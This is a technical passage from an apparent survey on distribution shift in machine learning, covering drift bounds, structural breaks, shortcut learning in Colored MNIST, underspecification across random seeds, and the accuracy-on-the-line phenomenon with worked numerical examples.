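The slope $c_t$ changes by *D* at each step, and one example arrives per step. A linear model cannot represent the sine wave, so its misspecification is about γ² however much data it has. The alternative is a *kernel class* of smooth curves built from sine and cosine waves, which has no misspecification here but needs more data. With a window of *r* examples, the statistical part is about 1/*r* for the linear class and $r^{-2/3}$ for the kernel class, and the non-stationarity is about *rD* for both. Choosing the best window for each gives bounds of order $\gamma^2+D^{1/2}$ for the linear class and $D^{2/5}$ for the kernel class. With γ = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, these are:

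| Drift *D* | Linear: window | Linear: bound | Kernel: window | Kernel: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.020 | 250 | 0.025 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 4,000 | 0.004 |

The linear class has the smaller bound at the faster drift, even though it cannot fit the true curve. At the slower drift, the kernel class can use enough examples to benefit from its flexibility. The ranking changes at a drift of about 0.00003.

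That figure should not be taken literally, because these are upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove a lower error. Capponi and colleagues' appendix contains a sharper bound that treats changes in the inputs and changes in the relation separately. In this example only the slope changes, and a slope that is wrong by *rD* causes a squared error of order $(rD)^2$, which is much smaller than *rD*. Choosing the windows again with this term gives a bound of $\gamma^2+D^{2/3}$ for the linear class and $D^{1/2}$ for the kernel class. At a drift of 0.0001, the kernel class has the lower bound, 0.010 compared with 0.012 for the linear class. At a drift of 0.001, the linear class still has the lower bound, 0.020 compared with 0.032 for the kernel class. The trade-off remains, but the simple model now becomes the better choice at a drift about six times higher.

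In the worst case, the full cost of non-stationarity is unavoidable. Capponi and colleagues prove that if past distributions may lie up to a distance *V* from the current one, every procedure has a worst-case excess error of at least a constant times

$$\text{misspecification} + \frac{1}{n} + V.$$

The proof for *V* compares two worlds, as in the example with inputs A and B. A rare input makes up a share *V* of cases, and its answer has just changed from 0 to 1 in one world and from 0 to −1 in the other. Any prediction for that input therefore has a squared error of at least 1 in one of the worlds. This confirms that the upper bound depends on *V* in the right way, but it does not confirm the role of model complexity, because the middle term is 1/*n* for every class. Mazzetto and Upfal's lower bound for classification does include the VC dimension.

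### Breaks and returning conditions

The gradual-drift formula is not useful after an abrupt break. If the distribution moves by 0.3 in a single step, *D* must be at least 0.3, and for *v* = 10 the best window is three examples, which gives a bound of 2.7. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) states more generally that such bounds are meaningful only if the drift rate is restricted or the discrepancy stays small over some chosen window.

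The usual response to a break is to discard everything before it. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can make forecasts worse. The simplest case of their model is a forecast that just averages past values. Suppose the mean has shifted by δ, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and *m* values have arrived since. If old values make up a share *w* of the average, the extra squared error is

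$$\delta^2w^2+\frac{1-w}{m},$$

in units of the noise variance. The first term is the bias from using old values, and the second is the variance, which falls because the average includes more values. The best share is $w = 1/(2m\delta^2)$, or as close to 1 as the data allow if this comes to more than 1.

With ten values since the break and a shift of 0.3, the best average includes 12 or 13 old values, which cuts the extra error from 0.100 to 0.072. The best average uses the whole history if the shift is 0.2, and almost none of it if the shift is 1. Old data also become less useful as new data accumulate. With 100 values since the break and the same shift of 0.3, only about six old values are worth keeping. Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regression, and add that old data are more useful if they were less noisy than the new.

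Using this result requires knowing the date and size of the break, and small breaks are hard to date. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a small break came after 25 of 100 observations, but on average the estimates placed it after 16. Methods that relied on the estimate used about 87 observations on average, although only 75 came after the break. Averaging the forecasts of models trained on windows of many different lengths, without estimating the date, worked better for small breaks, while estimating the date first usually worked better for large ones. When there was no break, using the full history was best, and the methods that allowed for a break lost at most 2% or 3% in accuracy.

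Pesaran and Timmermann note that if a relation changes and later changes back, early data become useful again while more recent data do not. For example, a seaside shop would forecast its December sales better from last winter's data than from last summer's. But any window counted back from December must include the summer to reach last winter. The drift terms in the bounds above use either the largest distance in the window or the sum of the steps, so they never fall as the window grows, even when the older data match the present. Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure has the same weakness, since it may stop at the summer and never reach the winter before it.

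Weighting past examples individually can solve this by giving the summer little or no weight, but the developer has to know which past periods resemble the present. According to Mazzetto and Upfal, methods that estimate this from the data need several examples from each period's distribution. In the shop's case, the developer can tell from the calendar which periods are similar, and can simply make the month an input to the model.

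Old data are most valuable if the correct answers never change. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (Aberlé, Quinn and Saday, 2026) studies a learner that predicts one case at a time and sees the correct answer after each prediction. A single rule from a known class determines every answer, but the distribution of inputs can change abruptly and without warning, which divides time into at most *n* epochs. Old examples therefore remain correct, and the learner never has a reason to discard them.

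The total number of mistakes then depends on what Aberlé and colleagues call the *epoch dimension*. This is the largest number of cases whose answers can all remain open until the learner sees them, when the cases arrive in *n* batches and each batch can depend on the answers to earlier ones. Any learner can be forced to make at least 0.32 times this many mistakes on average, even if it knows when each epoch begins. Their method makes at most $12(1+\ln T)$ times the epoch dimension in mistakes over *T* predictions, without knowing when the epochs begin or how many there are.

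For rules that divide *d*-dimensional inputs by a flat boundary, the epoch dimension is *dn* + 1, which is 51 for ten dimensions and five epochs. If the rule could change in every epoch, the figure would be *n* times the VC dimension, or 55. Keeping the rule fixed therefore helps very little in the worst case, because each new distribution can concentrate on inputs close to the boundary, where earlier examples do not determine the answer. It helps much more for other classes. If a rule consists of a cut-off on a scale and ten separate yes-or-no answers, the learner knows each answer once it has seen it and needs to refine only the cut-off. The epoch dimension over five epochs is then 15, compared with 55 if the rule could change.

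The two bounds for the flat boundary allow between 16 and about 9,000 mistakes in a million predictions. Even 9,000 mistakes would be an error rate under 1%, however far the inputs move. But this depends on the model seeing the correct answer after every prediction. Without that feedback, it could repeat the same mistake throughout an epoch.

### Constants, dependence and very large models

Developers cannot take a window length directly from these results. The first table sets all constants to 1, but their real values depend on the proof and are usually larger. If the statistical term were ten times as large, the best window for *v* = 10 would be 13,600 examples instead of 2,900, and the bound would be 0.41 instead of 0.09, the same values as for a VC dimension of 1,000. The direction of the effects is more dependable than the numbers. Faster drift favours shorter windows, and richer classes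 need longer ones.

The window bounds also assume that examples are independent, which data collected over time rarely are. Tomorrow's temperature is close to today's, so measuring both gives less information than two independent measurements would. If the correlation between consecutive values is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the average of 2,900 values is about as precise as the average of 150 independent ones. A developer would need a longer window for the same precision, and that window would contain more drift. Capponi and colleagues call independence a standard simplification and leave a full treatment of dependent data to future work. Mazzetto and Upfal cite a 2019 paper by Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang that gives guarantees for drifting, dependent data, as long as the dependence fades over time.

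With *D* = 0.00001, the first bound is above 1 for any window when the VC dimension of the class exceeds about 15,000. Very large neural networks far exceed that, so the bound gives no information about them. This does not mean that they will fail, and many predict well.

The number of parameters can greatly overstate how much data a model needs. Capponi and colleagues give the example of kernel classes with infinitely many dimensions. If the importance of the dimensions falls off exponentially, the complexity term is at most of order $(\log n)/n$, almost as small as for a linear model with a few inputs. If their importance falls off more slowly, the class needs much more data. Very wide neural networks often behave like kernel classes, so the amount of data they need may also depend on how quickly this importance falls off.

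In their work on the "virtue of complexity", Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and colleagues prove that forecasts can keep improving as a model gains parameters, because the extra parameters can reduce the variance of its predictions. But Capponi and colleagues point out that this theory assumes a stable environment, and that Kelly and Malamud list structural breaks as a subject for further research. A large network might therefore need a much shorter training window than its size suggests, but calculating its length would require knowing the network's effective complexity on the data in question and the rate of drift.

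## Controlled experiments on which patterns a model learns

The bounds above limit how much a model's error can rise after a shift, but they do not show which patterns a training procedure will pick up. Researchers investigate this by adding to the training data a pattern that predicts the answer. They train a model as usual, then remove or reverse the pattern in the test data to see how much the model depended on it.

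The standard illustration is a program that tells cows from camels. Most photographed cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the program can classify most photographs correctly by relying on the background, but it would then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this *shortcut learning* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as everyday use.

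### A planted colour

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, the best-known example of a planted pattern. The model classifies red or green handwritten digits as "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9). The experimenters reverse a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. They then colour the digits so that, in the training data, colour predicts the label better than shape does.

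In a simplified version, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour agrees with it 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in use. The two labels are equally common, and each cue's errors are independent of the other's. The best predictor on the training data then adds up the evidence as *log-odds*. A cue that is right with probability *q* contributes ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) in favour of the label it points to:

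$$\text{shape: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\ln 3\approx 1.10, \qquad \text{colour: } \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.20.$$

When the cues agree, the total is 3.30, a probability of 96%. When they conflict, the total is 1.10 in favour of the colour cue, a probability of 75%. Shape therefore changes the prediction's confidence but never its label. The best predictor gives the same answers as a rule based only on colour, and it scores 90% on held-out data and 10% in use. Its confidence is also wrong after the change. When the cues agree, it still gives a probability of 96% but is right only 25% of the time.

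A model that uses only shape scores 75% in both settings. A developer who compares the two models on held-out data will reject it because it scores 15 points lower than the colour model. With only 100 held-out images, the colour model scores higher more than 99% of the time, and a larger test set makes this result more certain.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, ran this experiment with the same percentages, using images of 0s and 1s. Over ten runs, models trained in the ordinary way averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data and 10% after the reversal. They also tried a method that reweights the training images so that colour no longer predicts the label. With these percentages, an image whose colour matches its label gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a mismatched image gets a weight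 of 5. The resulting model scored 75% both before and after the reversal, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. But the method requires the developer to know which feature is the problem.

Arjovsky and colleagues tried to do without that knowledge by using two training sets, in which colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time. The difference indicates that colour is unstable, but ordinary training pools the sets and so does not use this information. A network trained that way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% after the reversal. Their method, invariant risk minimization, scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given the images in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

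Whether invariant risk minimization succeeds depends on how often each feature matches the label. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could calculate what each method would learn from unlimited data. When shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, the practical form of invariant risk minimization relies on colour more than ordinary training does. After the relationship between colour and label is reversed, its squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for using shape alone. Kamath and colleagues also prove that the method can fail even with infinitely many training environments.

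Medical images contain similar cues that nobody planted. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs don't show, so the best predictor on those images has to use the ink. But the marks will be missing if the network is used before a doctor examines the patient.

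Puli and colleagues produced a similar effect by mixing two collections of chest X-rays. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. The network scored 89% on held-out images but 37%, worse than chance, when they reversed the proportions. They had added no visible mark to the images, but scanners and hospital procedures leave traces across the whole image, and these were enough to tell the collections apart.

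### Why training uses a cue it does not need

In Colored MNIST, colour supplies information that shape lacks, so a model has a reason to use it. It is harder to explain why models rely on backgrounds when an animal's shape is enough to identify it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks made as easy as possible. Shape always determines the class, its distribution never changes, and a simple linear rule can classify by shape alone. The misleading cue has only two values in training and is independent of shape within each class. They find two reasons why trained models still use the cue.

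One is what they call a *geometric skew*. Suppose a classifier describes each picture by two numbers. The shape number is positive for camels and negative for cows, and it is further from zero for animals that are easier to recognise. The background number is +1 for sand and −1 for grass. The classifier computes

$$\text{score} = w_s\times\text{shape} + w_b\times\text{background}$$

and answers "camel" if the score is positive. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, it gradually approaches the *max-margin* classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that put every training picture on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

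If every shape number is +1 or −1, the max-margin classifier gives the background zero weight. The margin constraint is $w_s+w_b\ge 1$ for animals on their usual background and $w_s-w_b\ge 1$ for animals on the unusual one, so any nonzero background weight increases the shape weight needed. The smallest solution is $w_s=1$ and $w_b=0$, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass.

Real animals vary in how easy they are to recognise, and a large group of pictures is likely to contain harder cases than a small one. Suppose the hardest picture with the usual background has a shape number of size 0.2, while the hardest of the few with the unusual background has one of size 1. The conditions become

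$$0.2\,w_s+w_b\ge 1, \qquad w_s-w_b\ge 1.$$

Using shape alone would require a weight of 5, for a sum of squares of 25. The smallest solution is $w_s=5/3$ and $w_b=2/3$, with a sum of squares of 3.2. This classifier classifies every training picture correctly, but it misclassifies an animal on the unusual background whenever the shape number is below 0.4. Such animals become common if the backgrounds switch.

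Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let ρ be the size of the shape weights needed to classify the unusual group alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. Then

$$1-2\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\; w_b\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

In the example ρ is 0.2, so the background weight must be between 0.11 and 4, and it is 0.67. As the unusual group shrinks, ρ approaches zero and the minimum background weight approaches 1. If the groups are equally hard, ρ is 1 and the weight must be zero. The theorem covers linear classifiers. It explains failures on real images only if larger groups need larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases, but they have not proved it.

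The other reason is a *statistical skew*, which can occur even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Suppose again that every shape number is +1 or −1, and that 90% of the animals have the usual background. Training starts with both weights at zero, so every picture initially has the same influence. The 10% with the unusual background cancel part of the effect of the other 90%, so the background weight at first grows 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight. Later steps reduce this reliance on the background only slowly, because by then the classifier gets every picture right and the steps have become tiny.

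For the exponential loss, a standard measure of error in such analyses, the weights after training time *t* have an exact formula. If *p* is the share of animals on the usual background,

$$w_b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_s=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

The background weight rises to 1.10, half the log-odds of a cue that is right 90% of the time, and stays there. The shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The ratio of background weight to shape weight is 0.26 at *t* = 100 and still 0.13 at *t* = 10,000. A classifier trained for a realistic time therefore still uses the background.

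Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way. They made two copies of each training image, one in which the misleading cue matched the label and one in which it opposed the label. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which images are hardest, so this added a statistical skew without a geometric one. Networks trained on the repeated data depended more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10 photographs.

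In another test, they tinted most of the training images of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no relation between tint and animal. When they tinted every test image green, a network's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. They trace this drop to a less visible correlation of the animal with a difference between the image's colour channels. So checking whether an obvious feature is correlated with the label may not reveal what a network will depend on.

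### Many models with the same score

A misleading cue is not necessary for failure. Underspecification can cause it too, because some arbitrary detail of training then decides which of the equally good models a developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the *SIR model* of an epidemic, which divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

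$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{S}{N}I-\frac{I}{D},$$

where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or *D* separately.

A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 per day, and a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days gives the same growth rate, 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2. Starting from one case in a population of 100,000, the two versions differ by less than 1% in the number infected over the first 20 days. A developer who fits both to some of those days and tests them on the others could not tell them apart, because real case counts vary by much more than 1%.

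Infections peak when each case infects only one other person. This happens once the susceptible share has fallen to 1/*R*, where *R* = β*D* is the number of people each early case infects. Solving the equations for the number infected at that point gives

$$\text{peak share infected}=1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}.$$

| Transmission rate | Days infectious | Early growth per day | *R* | Infected at peak | Ever infected |
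|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% | 51% |

At the peak, a hospital that planned for the second epidemic and got the first would have more than six times as many patients as it expected. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the fitted model had the right form, and only wrong values of β and *D* could make its forecasts wrong. The starting value for *D* in the fitting procedure determined the forecast. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus and surveys of how often people meet.

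Genetic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, have the same ambiguity. Nearby variants often occur together, so researchers keep one representative from each correlated cluster, and which one they keep hardly matters in the population they study. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from British data, choosing the representatives differently each time. The scores performed similarly on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British.

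The rank correlation between performance on British and non-British participants was only 0.135. If performance is roughly normally distributed, the better of two versions on British participants would also be the better one on non-British participants about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The version that used a standard rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than the others on British participants, but no better on non-British ones.

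### Training the same network again

Large neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to list all the equally good solutions. D'Amour and colleagues instead trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Between runs they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements such as the order of the data. They also retrained the final stage of BiT, a larger network, 30 times from a common starting point, varying the seed and the method of setting the new weights. They tested the networks on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in varied settings and positions.

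| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
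| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, which implies a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst of 50 networks if their accuracies follow a bell curve. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do well on distorted ones. Although the networks had nearly identical scores on ordinary images, two ResNet-50s gave different answers to 16% of those images on average, and to 51% of the ObjectNet images.

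However, the size of the effect depended on the test. On brightened images and ObjectNet, the ResNet-50s' accuracy varied only two or three times as much as on ordinary photographs. The fall in average accuracy was also far larger than the differences between seeds. Even the best of the 50 networks was probably wrong on about three-quarters of the pixelated images, so choosing the best seed would not have produced a reliable model.

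D'Amour and colleagues studied a more realistic shift with fewer networks. They trained ten to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Accuracy varied more between networks on these images than on images from familiar cameras. The new camera's test set was smaller, with 287 images against 3,712, but a statistical test suggested that this did not explain the difference.

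For two of the networks, a given predicted probability of disease corresponded to about the same actual rate of disease on the familiar cameras, but to very different rates on the new camera. A clinic that refers every patient above some probability would therefore refer different numbers of healthy patients, or miss different numbers of sick ones, depending on which network it used. A similar study of skin photographs gave weaker evidence, since the differences between networks were distinguishable from chance for only one of the four skin types tested.

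Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch and then adapted each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. A harder test included pairs that share most of their words without one implying the other, such as "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". The rank correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.07. The correlation between the standard test and tests with spelling mistakes was about 0.4, so the standard score partly predicted how well a version handled misspelled text.

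The seed also affected how much BERT relied on gender stereotypes. Every version was between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. But the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Versions adapted from the same original copy tended to have similar correlations. Developers usually start from a single published copy, so its reliance on stereotypes can carry over into many products.

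D'Amour and colleagues also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients. The models performed almost equally well on held-out records. Hospital staff order extra tests, at unusual hours, for patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test predicts illness as long as the hospital keeps its routines. When the researchers altered the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. A preliminary model trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out records, which suggests that the models did not need this information.

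### Language models from 2025 and 2026

Most language models undergo *pretraining* on a large body of text, then *fine-tuning* on a particular task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small language model 278 times with different seeds. The text described relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance from one to another, but never gave their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere. The final test mixed the two groups.

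Pretraining error was within 5% for all 278 models, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models scored 30% or more. The tenth of the models with the lowest pretraining error included two of these 15, and a random tenth would include one or two. Accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning kind, which had a median of 89%, was not a much better predictor of mixed-test accuracy. Models that failed the mixed test often did as well on these examples as models that passed it.

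Yang and Park also found evidence of the cause. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed test from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. In the original version, training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity raised their mixed-test accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate only its outputs made their predictions more like the good model's but did not improve their mixed-test accuracy. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers on the training distribution while organising the information differently, and this difference affects their accuracy when the task changes.

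The result partly carried over to Pythia, a family of public language models that its developers trained several times with different seeds. Yang and Park taught these models facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter model, and from 30% to 54% across ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. Both are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, and Yang and Park say they do not know whether seeds matter as much at larger scales.

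Larger models may vary less across random seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models gave to each next word. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. The larger ones later became more alike again, but the smallest did not. Agreement remained weaker on rare words and on words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns. Yang and Park's imitation experiment is also a reason for caution, because the models' outputs became more alike but their results on the new task did not improve.

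### Two failures that need different remedies

In Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 90%, the model with the highest held-out accuracy relies on colour and is the wrong one to deploy. A developer who wants the stable model, which relies on shape, has to accept held-out accuracy 15 points lower. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Under underspecification, by contrast, a good model scores as high on held-out data as the bad ones, so developers cannot use that score to identify it.

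The example changes from a structural failure to underspecification if shape also agrees with the label 90% of the time. The shape model and the colour model then both score 90% on held-out data. In a test of 10,000 images they disagree on about 1,800, and each is right on about half of those, so which model scores higher is a matter of chance. After the colours reverse, the shape model still scores 90% and the colour model scores 10%. If shape agrees with the label 95% of the time, the shape model scores higher on held-out data, so choosing the model with the higher score is correct.

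Underspecification is easier to fix, because an additional requirement can rule out the bad models without lowering the held-out score. The requirement could be a stress test, a measurement from outside the data, or the removal of an input such as the time stamps in the kidney records. D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging the predictions of many retrained models is less dependable, because the average includes the models that fail.

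Retraining with new seeds can help identify the problem. Puli and colleagues' networks all scored about 10% after the colours reversed, as one would expect if the training data favour the wrong rule. The ResNet-50s differed widely on pixelated images, which indicates that the training data did not determine their behaviour on such images. But consistent results do not rule out underspecification. In Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks, a classifier that uses only shape makes no mistakes, so its held-out score is at least as good as any other's. Gradient descent still favours a classifier that uses the background, for reasons unrelated to the seed. A developer could retrain such a model many times, get the same result each time, and wrongly conclude that no better model fits the data.

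### How often this happens in practice

Experiments with planted patterns show what training can do, but the experimenter chooses how strong the pattern is and how much it changes. In the simplified Colored MNIST, the colour model's accuracy in use is the share of images whose colour agrees with the label. It remains the better model until that share falls below 75%, so following colour would still be the right choice after a shift from 90% to 80%. The reversal to 10% makes the dependence on colour easy to see, but it is not evidence that real correlations often reverse. Nastl and Hardt's results with tabular data suggest that they do not.

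Counting published failures would not give a rate either. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviews 65 papers on the subject and observes that researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only after a test set has exposed a failure. Correlations that caused no trouble, or that held in every test set, go unrecorded.

Bell and Wang also found that researchers disagree about what counts as spurious. Some call any cue that is irrelevant to the task spurious, while others use the word for cues that fail on new data, that a person would not use, or that cause social harm. Statisticians traditionally mean a correlation that is not causal, but such a correlation can be stable. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so each helps to predict the other although neither causes the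 other. The number of models that rely on spurious correlations therefore depends on the definition.

Retraining with new seeds can also understate or overstate the problem. Changing only the seed produces only a small share of the possible models. D'Amour and colleagues expect varying the learning rate, batch size and other routine choices as well to reveal many more models with equal scores and different behaviour. But they applied the image distortions at the benchmark's highest intensity, and a camera in normal use may never produce images that bad. They found underspecification in every application they examined, but they chose the applications and tests themselves. Estimating how often it causes failures would require a sample of real uses not selected for difficulty.

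## Benchmarks that compare many models under natural shifts

Researchers created most of the shifts in the previous section, but benchmarks of natural shifts use data that already differ for ordinary reasons, such as photographs from another camera or tissue samples from another hospital. Held-out accuracy is much more useful for comparing models under these shifts, because on many of the benchmarks the model that does better on held-out data also does better after the shift.

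### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They took pairs of datasets with the same kinds of labels and trained models on the first dataset of each pair, more than 3,000 models in all, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They then tested every model on held-out data from the first dataset and on data from the second. Their charts show each model as a point, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

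Both axes use a *probit* scale, which plots each accuracy as a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. The share of the curve below that point equals the accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A step from 98% to 99%, which halves the remaining errors, is about eleven times as long on this scale as a step from 50% to 51%.

On this scale the points often fall almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on the newer ImageNet-V2, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in OOD accuracy (*R²* = 0.996). For 162 models that identify land use from satellite images, tested on images from later years, the figure is 98.4%. In most of these comparisons, training for longer, changing the settings or using more data from the same source only moved a model along the line.

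In a 2019 study, Benjamin Recht and colleagues created ImageNet-V2 by collecting new test images, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Small differences in the procedure were still enough to lower accuracy substantially. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the old test images for years, but the newest models kept their lead over older models on the new images. They should have lost that lead if researchers had merely fitted them to the old ones.

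Keeping the same ranking does not mean keeping the same accuracy. Take a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale:

| Held-out accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD error ÷ held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 |

All the models get worse under the shift but keep their ranking. The best model is still the right choice, but it makes five times as many mistakes as its test score suggests. The satellite images also show a strong linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift, along with a large drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for models trained partly on images from the later years and 32.3% for models trained only on earlier images.

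A developer could also use the line to predict accuracy under the shift, but only after someone has measured other models under the same shift or estimated the line from how often models agree on unlabelled data.

### Why a ranking can survive a shift

The bounds from learning theory do not predict such a line. They limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, and within that limit the models could fall in any order. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce a line. The inputs of two equally common classes form two round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift moves the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, moves the other centre to the opposite point, and multiplies σ by γ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

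$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform.

The first term is a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The second is each classifier's deviation from that line, which depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 100,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.003, so the deviation is close to zero.

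The line therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift changes features that some classifiers use more than others, the second term can be large and differ between classifiers. An attacker who knows the models can choose such a shift.

The formula also assumes that the clouds stay equally wide in all directions. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Miller and colleagues show that adding the same amount of noise in every direction can then break the linear trend. On CIFAR-10, independent noise on each pixel gave an *R²* of 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs gave 0.93. This supports the theory, but it covers only one of the ways in which real shifts differ.

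### Effective robustness

If better held-out accuracy usually brings better OOD accuracy, a method meant to make models robust should raise their OOD accuracy above the line, not just move them along it. *Effective robustness* is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its held-out score. For a model that scores 90% on held-out data, the line in the table predicts 81.5% after the shift, so if the model scores 85%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points.

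Effective robustness is useful for comparing training methods but is a poor basis for choosing a model to use. A model with 95% held-out accuracy and 87.5% OOD accuracy has no effective robustness, but it makes fewer mistakes after the shift than the model with 3.5 points. Miller and colleagues point out that a model can even rise above the line by guessing. If the 95% model answers half of its cases on a two-class task by coin toss, its held-out accuracy falls to 72.5% and its OOD accuracy to 68.8%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of 66.2% at that held-out accuracy, so guessing has raised the model's effective robustness by 2.5 points.

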